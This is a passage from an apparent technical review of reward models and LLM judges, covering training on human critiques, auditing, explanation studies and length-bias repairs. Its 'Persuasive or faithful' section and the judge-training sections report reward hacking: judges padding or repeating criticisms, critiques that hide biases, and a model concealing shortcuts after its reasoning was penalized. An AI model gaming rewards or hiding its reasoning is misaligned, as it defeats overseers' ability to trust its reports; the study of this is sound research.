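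The reference reasons also come only partly from people. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged three annotators' comments into one explanation. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and a set of preferences from Chatbot Arena, had no comments, so the researchers told Gemini which response was better and asked it to justify that choice. Gemini also decided whether each judge's reasons matched the reference reasons.

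Unsurprisingly, Gemini 3 Pro did best of the judges. Only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 had mismatched reasons, and fewer than 2% did on the other two benchmarks. On those two, the score measures how closely a judge's reasons resemble Gemini's own justification of a known answer. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini about which reasons matched in 53 examples, but they did not check the reference reasons themselves.

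*R-Align* also confirms that training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. Training Qwen3-14B this way raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons passed raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut that share to 29.2%. A language model averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training, 59.4 after training with the verdict-only judge, and 61.7 after training with the judge rewarded for both.

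### How judges exploit a reward for matching

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested two ways to check automatically whether a critique is sound. They labelled 49 critiques by hand and had GPT-5 mini assess them. The model agreed with the hand labels 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it compared their main points with a human critique of the same responses. Human critiques evidently contain information that this model couldn't derive on its own.

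Wang, Wang and colleagues first measured similarity by recall, as in the Qwen team's test. The judge learned to make more and more criticisms, which raised its reward in training but lowered its accuracy on benchmarks. They switched to F1, which also depends on how many of the judge's own points match human ones. After longer training, the judge began repeating the same criticism and its critiques became too long, so they had to prompt the scoring model to check for repetition first.

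Average precision may have a similar weakness, because adding reasons to the end of a list never lowers it. The Qwen team limited the length of the list only in testing.

In the final design, a correct verdict earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the F1 similarity between the judge's critique and the human critique was above 0.5. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second reward model, trained alongside the judge, predicted the bonus from the judge's critique and the responses.

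For a judge with 7 billion parameters, this raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 71.3% to 73.8%. The reported average over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the new judge's seven scores average only 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points rather than 3.2. A language model trained with the new judge won 52% of comparisons against one trained with a verdict-only judge and lost 39%.

The critiques also became more useful for fixing mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of answers with a critique and told it to make only the changes the critique called for. On a set of 164 programming problems, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct with the new judge's critiques and 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's, a difference of about eight problems. Both judges critiqued answers that the same model had selected, so the difference should come from the critiques.

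### Turning human critiques into key points

The bonus reduces a human critique to one number, which doesn't tell the judge what it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep the separate points. One model learns from human critiques to write the key points that a good critique of any two responses should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ for the number of points in each group, the score is

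$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If there are three key points about the summaries and a critique covers A's length and wrong figure but doesn't mention B's missing finding, it scores 4/5, or 0.80. If it instead claims that B covers every finding, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A false claim about a key point therefore lowers the score more than leaving the point out, but false claims about anything else don't affect it.

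A right verdict earns $1 + 0.5q$. If all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair end in the wrong verdict, the judge gets one of its critiques back with the points marked, but not the right answer, and tries once more. If the second attempt succeeds, training uses it in place of the original.

Li and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods on the same base models. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks, in percent.

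| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The two earlier methods give nearly the same results as training on verdicts alone, a much weaker outcome than their own studies report. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Qwen team's method, which needs human reasons for every example and so was trained on 12,000 pairs, while the other methods in the table had 60,000.

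Human reasons alone don't explain EnGRICH's lead, either. In one test with Gemma, Li and colleagues stopped training the model that writes the key points once it had learned from the human critiques. The judge's average fell to 66.7%, slightly lower than with training on verdicts alone. But the judge's critiques still agreed with human ones better than when the researchers removed the key-point reward.

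In the full method, the model that writes the key points keeps learning throughout, mainly by writing key points that give higher scores to critiques with the right verdict. So key points learned only from people made the critiques more like people's without making the verdicts more accurate. The verdicts became more accurate after further training had adjusted the key points to favour right verdicts.

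### Rewarding agreement without human reasons

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) rewards critiques without comparing them to human ones. The judge evaluates each pair eight times. Its average verdict, combined with its verdicts from earlier rounds of training, serves as the right answer. A critique gets a small bonus if it supports that answer and is among the most similar in meaning to the judge's other critiques of the same pair.

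Across four base models, this method beat ordinary training on human labels by 1.0 to 1.6 points on average over five benchmarks. Removing the critique bonus lowered the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 1.3 points. Liang and colleagues did use human labels for one step, which was to remove pairs that the judge already got right all eight times.

A bonus for similar critiques can reward a judge that has bad reasons, such as one that always chooses the longer response and praises its thoroughness. Accuracy rose anyway, so some of the gain from rewarding critiques in the other studies may come from steadier training rather than from the human content of the reasons.

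### Whether human reasons are the right standard

A judge gets no credit for a sound reason that is missing from the human list. In one of the Qwen team's examples, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Both responses discuss Geoffrey Howe, one of her ministers. An annotator correctly pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas, and a response that mentioned this could have cleared up the user's confusion. But the remark didn't criticize either response, so GPT-5 dropped it, and a judge that made the same point would get no credit.

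GPT-5 also discarded comments that conflicted with each other. The list can therefore leave out disagreements between annotators about a response, and a judge that described such a disagreement would get no credit for it.

*R-Align* acknowledges that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but considers this a small problem in practice because the strongest models mostly match the reference reasons. This agreement might mean that the reasons are objective, or that strong language models tend to justify a choice in similar ways, especially when one of them wrote the reference.

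People may also come up with their reasons after they have chosen. An annotator who finds A's 160 words tiresome might choose B, then look for a fault in A to write down and notice that it gives a wrong figure. The error is a good reason to prefer B, but it isn't why this annotator did. A judge trained on such explanations learns how people justify their choices, which may differ from how they make them.

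### Persuasive or faithful

None of these rewards measures whether the verdict depended on the critique. A judge could choose the shorter response, separately list the faults that an annotator would notice, and earn the full reward whenever the shorter response was the preferred one.

The higher accuracy on JudgeBench is some evidence against such a complete split. Training on reasons may make the judge look for real faults before it chooses and base its choice on what it finds. But the same training could also improve the judge's sense of which response is better, and the verdict could come directly from that sense, unaffected by the critique. Editing the critiques before and after training would help separate these explanations, but none of the five studies seems to have tried it.

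If the verdict doesn't follow from the critique, rewarding human-like reasons could make the critique more misleading. One-sided praise is a sign that the judge may not have checked anything. Training on human reasons removes that sign, even if response length still decides some of the verdicts.

The reward also discourages critiques that disclose a bias. A judge that wrote "I chose B because it is shorter" would be reporting its bias accurately, but annotators would rarely give that reason, so the critique would receive little or no reward. Training can raise the reward by removing either the bias or the admission, and the admission may be easier to remove.

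*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a similar effect in a model that was not a judge. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The pressure on a judge is milder, because a judge can also earn the reward by finding real faults. But in both cases training rewards or penalizes what the model writes about its decision, so it can change the writing without changing the decision.

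## What an auditor can check

People audit a reward model to learn either why a particular response won (a case audit) or what the model favours over, say, 100,000 judgments (a population audit). A complaint about one bad answer calls for a case audit. A developer about to train a language model needs a population audit, because training picks up whatever the reward favours overall, including tendencies too weak to notice in any single judgment.

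### Both audits on the two summaries

Suppose an auditor asks why summary B beat summary A. Under the formula used earlier, B led by 1.7, and correctness contributed 1.0 of that. This gives the auditor reason to look for a factual error in A, but the auditor must compare the whole summary with the report to find it. With a critique that reads "A gives 40% where the report has 14%," the auditor can go straight to the error and confirm it within a minute, but this doesn't show that the error affected the verdict.

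Suppose a developer has score vectors for 100,000 such pairs. Averaging each attribute's contribution to the winner's lead gives a profile of the reward model, and these averages add up exactly to the average lead. If correctness contributed 60% of the average lead in the old version and 35% in the new one, the profile would reveal a change that no single case could show. Both versions should score the same responses, or a change in the responses could look like a change in the reward model. The developer can also correlate each score with word count. A correlation of −0.4 between correctness and length would give reason to suspect that the correctness score penalizes length, although longer summaries may simply contain more errors.

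When the weights depend on the prompt, as they do in ArmoRM, the developer has to multiply each prompt's weight by its score gap before averaging. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.8 on a tenth of the prompts, where the responses differ by 2 points on safety, and a weight of zero on the rest, where they don't differ. Safety then contributes $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 2 = 0.16$ to the average lead. Multiplying the average weight (0.08) by the average gap (0.2) gives only 0.016, a tenth of the correct figure.

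### Flaws that have no score

Suppose A also cites a study that doesn't exist. Its correctness score might fall from 2 to 1, as it might for a second wrong figure. The developer with 100,000 score vectors can't count the invented citations or tell whether the reward model penalizes them, because no score records them separately. The developer could add an attribute for citations, but only after someone thinks of the problem.

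A critique can name a flaw missing from a preset list of attributes and show where it is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code, to attach each comment to a quoted passage of the answer. A comment attached to A's invented citation would give the auditor a specific reference to look up.

Before anyone can count such comments, someone has to sort the critiques into categories. With 100,000 critiques, that will usually be another language model, and its mistakes matter most for rare flaws. Suppose 2,000 of the critiques mention an invented citation. The coding model catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the others, so it flags $1{,}900 + 2{,}940 = 4{,}840$ critiques. The reported rate is 4.8% when the true rate is 2%, and most of the flagged critiques are false alarms. If people code a sample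 by hand to estimate both error rates, the developer can correct the total:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0484 - 0.03}{0.95 - 0.03} = 0.02$$

Here $s$ is the share of real mentions that the coding model catches, and $f$ is the share of other critiques that it wrongly flags. The correction works only if those rates hold for all the critiques. If a new version of the judge writes in a different style, the coding model may make more mistakes on its critiques, and the developer may see a trend that isn't there.

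The coding model may also have to decide whether a complaint is true, and well-written text can sway it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. The models accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had rated "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added. Models that check critiques of text may be harder or easier to fool, so a developer should test them before relying on their counts.

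Even perfect coding of the critiques counts only what they mention. A judge that never detects invented citations will produce a count of zero. So will a judge that responds to a factor without mentioning it, like those that Marioriyad and colleagues influenced with made-up dates.

### Predicting the next judgment

An explanation that describes how a judge works should help people predict the judge's next verdict. If response B won because response A broke the word limit, A should do better once the user raises the limit to 200 words. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for such predictions simulatability.

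*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) uses simulatability to compare two families of explanation. The first is feature attribution, in which a program changes parts of the input to find which part most affects the model's answer, and a template puts the result into words ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences"). The second is the self-written rationale, in which the model explains its own answer, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards.

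The study tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, saw the first question and the tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second question. It did this both with and without the explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

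| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

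Rewriting the attributions in more fluent prose removed most of their value. Rationales that the models wrote after answering also helped little, even though they were about as fluent as the step-by-step reasoning.

The larger gains are harder to interpret because the prompts that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini leave out the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage supplies facts that help answer the second question, even if it reveals nothing about the model. In one example, the reasoning mentioned that the passage didn't discuss an "Office of Eastern Medicine," which was what the second question asked about. To check for this effect, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini Llama's reasoning while it predicted the other two models' answers. The gain fell only from 24.0 points to an average of 18.2, so roughly three quarters of it wasn't specific to Llama. The sentence attributions did more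 than supply arbitrary facts from the passage, since randomly chosen sentences added only 4.5 points for Llama. But with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain from the most influential sentence shrank from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9 points.

Hong and Roth's results can't show whether scores or critiques make a reward model more predictable. They studied models that answer questions, not reward models. Their predictor was a language model, and people might benefit from different explanations. Their attributions also point to pieces of text, whereas a score vector rates qualities.

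*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies three scalar reward models, including FsfairX, which supplied ArmoRM's frozen parameters. A separate language model, the explainer, receives two responses, with the higher-scoring one marked, and lists behaviours that the reward model may be rewarding. For the summaries, it might write "gives figures that match the source." The researchers then add that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring response's reward rises and the higher-scoring response's reward falls.

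Explanations from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes passed both tests 19% to 23% of the time. Free-text explanations by GPT-4o passed 35% to 38% of the time, and the explainer reached 38% to 48% after training on which of its explanations had passed. Free text therefore described what changed these rewards better than the fixed list did, though more than half of even the best explanations failed. The fixed list differs from a score vector because the older method applies its attributes to the reward models from outside, while ArmoRM computes its reward from its own attribute scores.

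### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes predicting a judge's verdict from noticing that the verdict is wrong, and proposes measuring whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Nobody seems to have run such a test with people reviewing reward model verdicts, but several studies have tested people reviewing other AI work.

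In the best-known early example, the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record each one, so that they knew the right answer. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than other contractors, even though those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also invented bugs. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or edit them, wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, but more than those of unaided contractors.

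Critiques with more comments contained more reports of real bugs, but also more reports of bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing how strongly their search for a critique favoured extra comments, but they didn't know which balance would help reviewers most.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless." When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating, compared with 6% when second contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques. The gap exaggerates how much reading a critique helps, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. Flagging is useful in itself, since an auditor with 100,000 cases can open the flagged ones first.

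CriticGPT looks for faults, but many explanations give reasons to accept an answer, which can make people too trusting. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems that most participants couldn't solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

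| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they still accepted more right ones than people who saw no explanation. But the drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about seven judgments, so it could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues describe the model's reasoning as persuasive but not informative. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. They rated it the least helpful kind of explanation. The one-sided argument got the highest rating,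 although people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

A larger experiment found clearer harm from explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, 70% of them correct. People accepted 71.5% of the answers when they saw the whole article, 64.7% when they saw three retrieved passages, and 86.5% when they saw an AI's explanation. Their overall accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and these differences weren't statistically significant. But the averages imply that people caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the article, 81% with the passages and only 40% with the explanation. Overall accuracy differed much less because most of the answers were right, and the same would happen with a reward model that is usually right.

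The people who saw explanations had no access to the article, so they couldn't check anything. Irons and colleagues had also told the AI to justify the answer. A critique shown next to both responses should do less harm if reviewers read the responses. They may not read them, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people inspect the evidence behind an AI's answer even when they have links to it.

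*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) found a similar difference between evidence and explanations. People and an AI checker each checked single sentences from an AI's responses against the web. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them the checker's search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the checker's explanation, label and confidence, they relied on it too much. As people gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

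Explanations can reduce over-reliance on an AI's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI. When the advice was wrong, they recovered from the error 47.5% of the time with an explanation and 27.5% without one. They also followed correct advice more often when it was explained. Explanations may have helped because LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so people could check each step of an argument against the text. An auditor can check a critique of the two summaries in a similar way, but needs the report to verify a claim like "misstates one figure."

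### Testing the model itself

An auditor can also ignore the explanations and test the reward model directly. Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to measure length bias, and their tests also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards particular orders of answers. A test like this can reveal a bias that doesn't appear in any score or critique, as long as someone thinks to test for it.

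Reward Auditor, by Zang and colleagues, turns this approach into a statistical test. It takes pairs of responses from RM-Bench and makes ten kinds of change that shouldn't affect which response is better. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the responses, for example by substituting synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating them. The test tracks the reward model's confidence in the better response, which is the Bradley–Terry probability, and not only whether the verdict flips. Suppose response A gets a reward of 0.4 and the better response, B, gets 1.5. The model's confidence in B is then 0.75. If synonyms changed the rewards to 0.7 and 1.2, it would fall to 0.62. An accuracy test would miss this change because B would still score higher.

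For each pair $i$, let $M_i$ be the confidence before the change and $M'_i$ the confidence after it. The size of the effect is the average drop divided by its standard deviation:

$$\hat e = \frac{\overline{\Delta M}}{\text{sd}(\Delta M)}, \qquad \Delta M_i = M_i - M'_i$$

The program tests whether chance could explain the drop by repeatedly flipping the signs of the differences at random and counting how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. It also corrects for running many tests, to limit false alarms.

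Zang and colleagues report that 21 of 26 reward models failed on chat questions, though their own table shows a significant drop for 22. ArmoRM's confidence fell when the responses contained synonyms (an effect of 0.35) or were in another language (0.50), but no change to the prompt affected it significantly. FsfairX's confidence fell in both of those cases, and also when the prompt ended with an irrelevant username (0.50) or web link (0.47). The two models share their frozen parameters, so the difference must come from the layers on top. An auditor could not learn this from a single score vector. But some of these drops may be reasonable, since a synonym can blur a factual error and a user who writes in English may have no use for an answer in another language.

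Zang and colleagues tested whether the test predicts anything about training, using five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. With each, they trained one language model on clean text and another on text with the same kinds of changes, then had GPT-5 compare the two. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the language model trained on changed text did against the one trained on clean text, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation is strong for a sample of ten, but choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate it. The comparison also measures robustness to these changes, not which reward model produces the best language model.

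Reward Auditor needs only the rewards, but Nadaf's reward-lens needs the model's parameters, so auditors can't use it on AI companies' private reward models. It applies the output layer's weights to the hidden state after each of the network's 32 layers to show where the preference between two responses forms. In a scalar Skywork model, the gap between the two responses' scores reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the point varied much more from pair to pair. The method shows where a preference forms, but not whether it concerns correctness or length.

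Nadaf's component swaps gave a starker result in the Skywork model than in ArmoRM. For one pair of responses, a component in the last layer made the largest direct contribution to the reward, but swapping its activity had almost no effect. Swapping a component in the first layer had the largest effect. An auditor who relied on the list of contributions would have picked out the last-layer component instead of the first-layer one.

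Swapping every component takes about 30 minutes per pair on one high-end processor, while the layer-by-layer view takes about five seconds. For 100,000 pairs, the swaps would take nearly six years and the layer-by-layer view about six days, so for now the swaps are practical only for case audits or small samples.

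## How people correct the judgments

Once people find a bias in a reward model, they can correct it by changing a weight, a single attribute score, the criterion or instruction that a judge follows, the text of a critique, or the training data.

| Change | What it reaches | Cost | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight in a formula | Every verdict that uses the weight | Seconds, plus a test of the new formula | Pairs on which the old weight was right |
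| One attribute score | One response | One careful reading | Nothing else |
| A criterion or instruction | Every later verdict made with it | A few sentences, plus retesting | Any verdict, in ways nobody can calculate beforehand |
| The text of a critique | One response, if the verdict depends on the text | One careful reading and a rewrite | Nothing else |
| The training data | Every verdict | New labels and computation | Any verdict |

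Suppose a reward model favours long answers. The repair looks quite different in the two formats.

### Repairing a length bias in a score vector

The hypothetical small version of ArmoRM had this fault before its verbosity correction. It multiplied helpfulness by 0.8 and correctness by 0.2, which gave the 160-word summary A a total of 3.8 and the 80-word summary B a total of 3.5. A developer can subtract $k$ for each point of verbosity. A has three more verbosity points than B, so B scores higher when $3k$ exceeds 0.3, or $k$ exceeds 0.10.

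The same penalty applies to every other prompt. Suppose another user asks for a full explanation with no word limit. A long answer scores 3.6 for helpfulness, 3.5 for correctness and 4 for verbosity. A short answer that skips a step scores 3.0, 3.5 and 1. The long answer should win, and it leads by 0.48 before the penalty, so it stays ahead only if $k$ is below 0.16. Any penalty between 0.10 and 0.16 produces the right verdict in both examples. The earlier example's correction of 0.26 per point would make the short answer win here.

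The developer could instead lower the weight on helpfulness, the score that length affects. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, B beats A 3.5 to 3.4, and the long explanation still wins by 0.24. But every difference in helpfulness now counts half as much, including differences unrelated to length.

ArmoRM's rule of zero correlation also removes credit that longer answers deserve, and a short calculation shows how much. Write a score as $s = m + bv$, where $v$ is verbosity, $m$ is the credit the response deserves and $b$ is the bias per point of verbosity. Longer answers often cover more, so suppose that deserved credit rises by $g$ per point on average. To leave no correlation between the score and verbosity, the developer must subtract

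$$\lambda = b + g$$

per point. If $b$ is 0.1 and $g$ is 0.2, the subtraction is three times the size of the bias. A padding test gets around this problem, because filler raises $v$ and leaves $m$ roughly where it was. The change in the score per point of verbosity then estimates $b$ alone.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes ways to remove the effect of response length from the rewards of already trained models. Even a simple length penalty notably improved results on RewardBench, and more refined corrections helped nearly every reward model. However, Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty can backfire when used in training.

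### Editing a reward model that has no scores

A scalar reward model has no verbosity weight to change, but its output layer is still a weighted sum of the hidden state. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit those weights and nothing else. They train a small encoder on preference pairs, word counts and controlled rewrites until one of its outputs, $z$, tracks length. They then calculate $C$, the covariance of each number in the hidden state with $z$, and replace the output weights $w$ with

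$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

The covariance between the edited reward and $z$ is $(1-\lambda)\,w^\top C$ on the data used to compute $C$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 therefore halves the reward's dependence on the length signal, and setting it to 1 removes the covariance.

Liu, Miao and colleagues prepared similar edits for confidence, formatting, sycophancy and other attributes. They limited how much each edit could reduce accuracy on ordinary preference pairs, and used a ranking procedure to choose which edits to apply to each new dataset. Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%, while the better of two retraining methods reached 56.8%. On another test of bias, the edits raised accuracy from 67.0% to 73.9% and retraining to 71.6%, although retraining did better for two of the five models.

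The repair also limited how much answers lengthened during training. A small Qwen model's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with one of the original reward models and 285 after training with the edited version. An LLM judge rated the answers slightly higher after training with the edited version.

All three benchmarks in the study focus on bias, so they provide little evidence about pairs where the longer answer deserves to win. The labels on the edits are also imprecise. The encoder's outputs had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the attributes they were supposed to track, so an edit for "length" probably changes other things too. Still, these results show that people can make this kind of repair without a score vector, although Liu, Miao and colleagues had to build the named weight that a score vector offers from the start.

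### Changing the weight of a discovered feature

SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, has many more weights to change. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. SARM puts one halfway through a language model, discards the later layers and trains one weight $w_i$ for each feature:

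$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The version built on Llama-3 8B has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any response. The features come from ordinary text, and GPT-4o then describes them from passages that activate them, so nobody has to rate attributes.

Changing a feature's weight can't affect the reward for a response if the feature is inactive for that response. To test a correction, Zhang, Shi and colleagues chose the feature most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards rose for the safe responses to RewardBench 2's safety prompts and hardly changed for all other responses taken together. But those other responses included both unsafe responses and responses to every other kind of prompt, so a rise among the unsafe ones could have gone unnoticed. The comparison also doesn't show whether more verdicts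 were right after the change.

People also need to check the feature descriptions. GPT-4o described one feature as ethical considerations, but the feature also activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A developer who raised its weight to encourage ethical answers might get polite closing lines.

SARM's accuracy doesn't seem to suffer from this design. The larger version scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 66.5% for ArmoRM.

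### Fitting the weights to new labels

People often know which response they prefer without knowing what attribute weights would produce that preference. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate these weights from examples. They had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, with a separate call for each attribute and each order of the responses. They then fitted new weights to the preference labels of each of 17 datasets without changing the judges' attribute comparisons. The weighted sum of these comparisons replaces the judge's own overall verdict.

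Average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, where differences in style make the labels easy to predict. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points.

For four judges, Cao, Liu and colleagues compared reweighting with fine-tuning on the same labels. The table shows agreement with the labels, in percent.

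| Judge | Unchanged | Reweighted, 256 labels per dataset | Fine-tuned, 256 labels per dataset | Reweighted, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

Reweighting worked best for all four judges when labels were scarce. With all the training labels, about 2,000 per dataset on average, fine-tuning worked best for three of them. This makes sense because fine-tuning can also change how a judge assesses an attribute, which takes more examples.

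Reweighting helps most when judges score attributes similarly but weight them differently. This seems to be common, since judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. However, they agreed on only 64.2% of the comparisons for factual accuracy. If a judge misses a wrong figure in a summary, no weight on accuracy will make it penalize that error.

The fitted weights also show why a single length penalty won't suit everyone. Labellers, whether people or models, tended to favour wordier responses in one dataset and shorter ones in another.

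The method needs few labels but takes 174 calls to the judge per pair. Using only the six attributes with the largest weights cut this to 12 calls and kept 70% to 87% of the gain for the four judges, though Cao, Liu and colleagues had to fit all the attributes to find those six.

### Correcting a single score

A person who disagrees with one score can replace it. Suppose someone lowers A's correctness from 3.0 to 2.0 because of the wrong figure. In the formula without a penalty, A's total falls from 3.8 to 3.6, and A still beats B. The person can see that correctness has too little weight for the correction to change the result.

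This kind of correction comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then bases its answer only on them, much as ArmoRM bases its total on attribute scores. Correcting one concept often corrected the answer. In one model, however, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Its developers had trained it to prioritize accurate answers far above accurate concepts, so its concept values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

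Correcting concepts can also introduce new errors, as a more recent test with images shows. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a correction that raised the values of concepts labelled as present in each picture. It fixed 41.1% of the errors on ImageNet, a standard photograph dataset, but made 2.7% of the right answers wrong. Because right answers were much more common than errors before the correction, this comes to about 29 new errors for every 100 fixed. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) has the closest example with text. A model predicted the wrong rating for a review because it had detected "Customer Expectations," which the review didn't mention. Correcting that one concept gave the right rating.

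Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model of this type with ten attributes. Their experiments don't test what happens when a person changes a score at the time of a verdict. They address an earlier problem, which is that labelling every pair on every attribute costs too much. Their method picks the labels that should reduce the model's uncertainty most:

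$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability, under one plausible version of the model, that B beats A on some attribute, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. If two versions give 0.9 and 0.1, a label would settle their disagreement, and the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If both give 0.5, the gain is zero.

The attribute scores became accurate faster with this method than with randomly chosen labels, but accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same. GPT-4o acted as the annotator, and people may give noisier labels.

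### Changing a judge's instructions

A critique writer has no length weight to adjust, so the easiest correction is to change its instructions. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested several general changes on five LLM judges. To test for length bias, it had each judge compare 50 pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer response minus the share for the shorter, ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

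Soumik then asked the judges to score five criteria, to reason step by step, or to judge in both orders. No strategy reduced length bias in every model, but step-by-step analysis reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for formatted text from 0.68 to 0.49. Telling the judges directly to ignore length might work better, but telling them to favour shorter answers would make Claude Sonnet 4's length bias worse.

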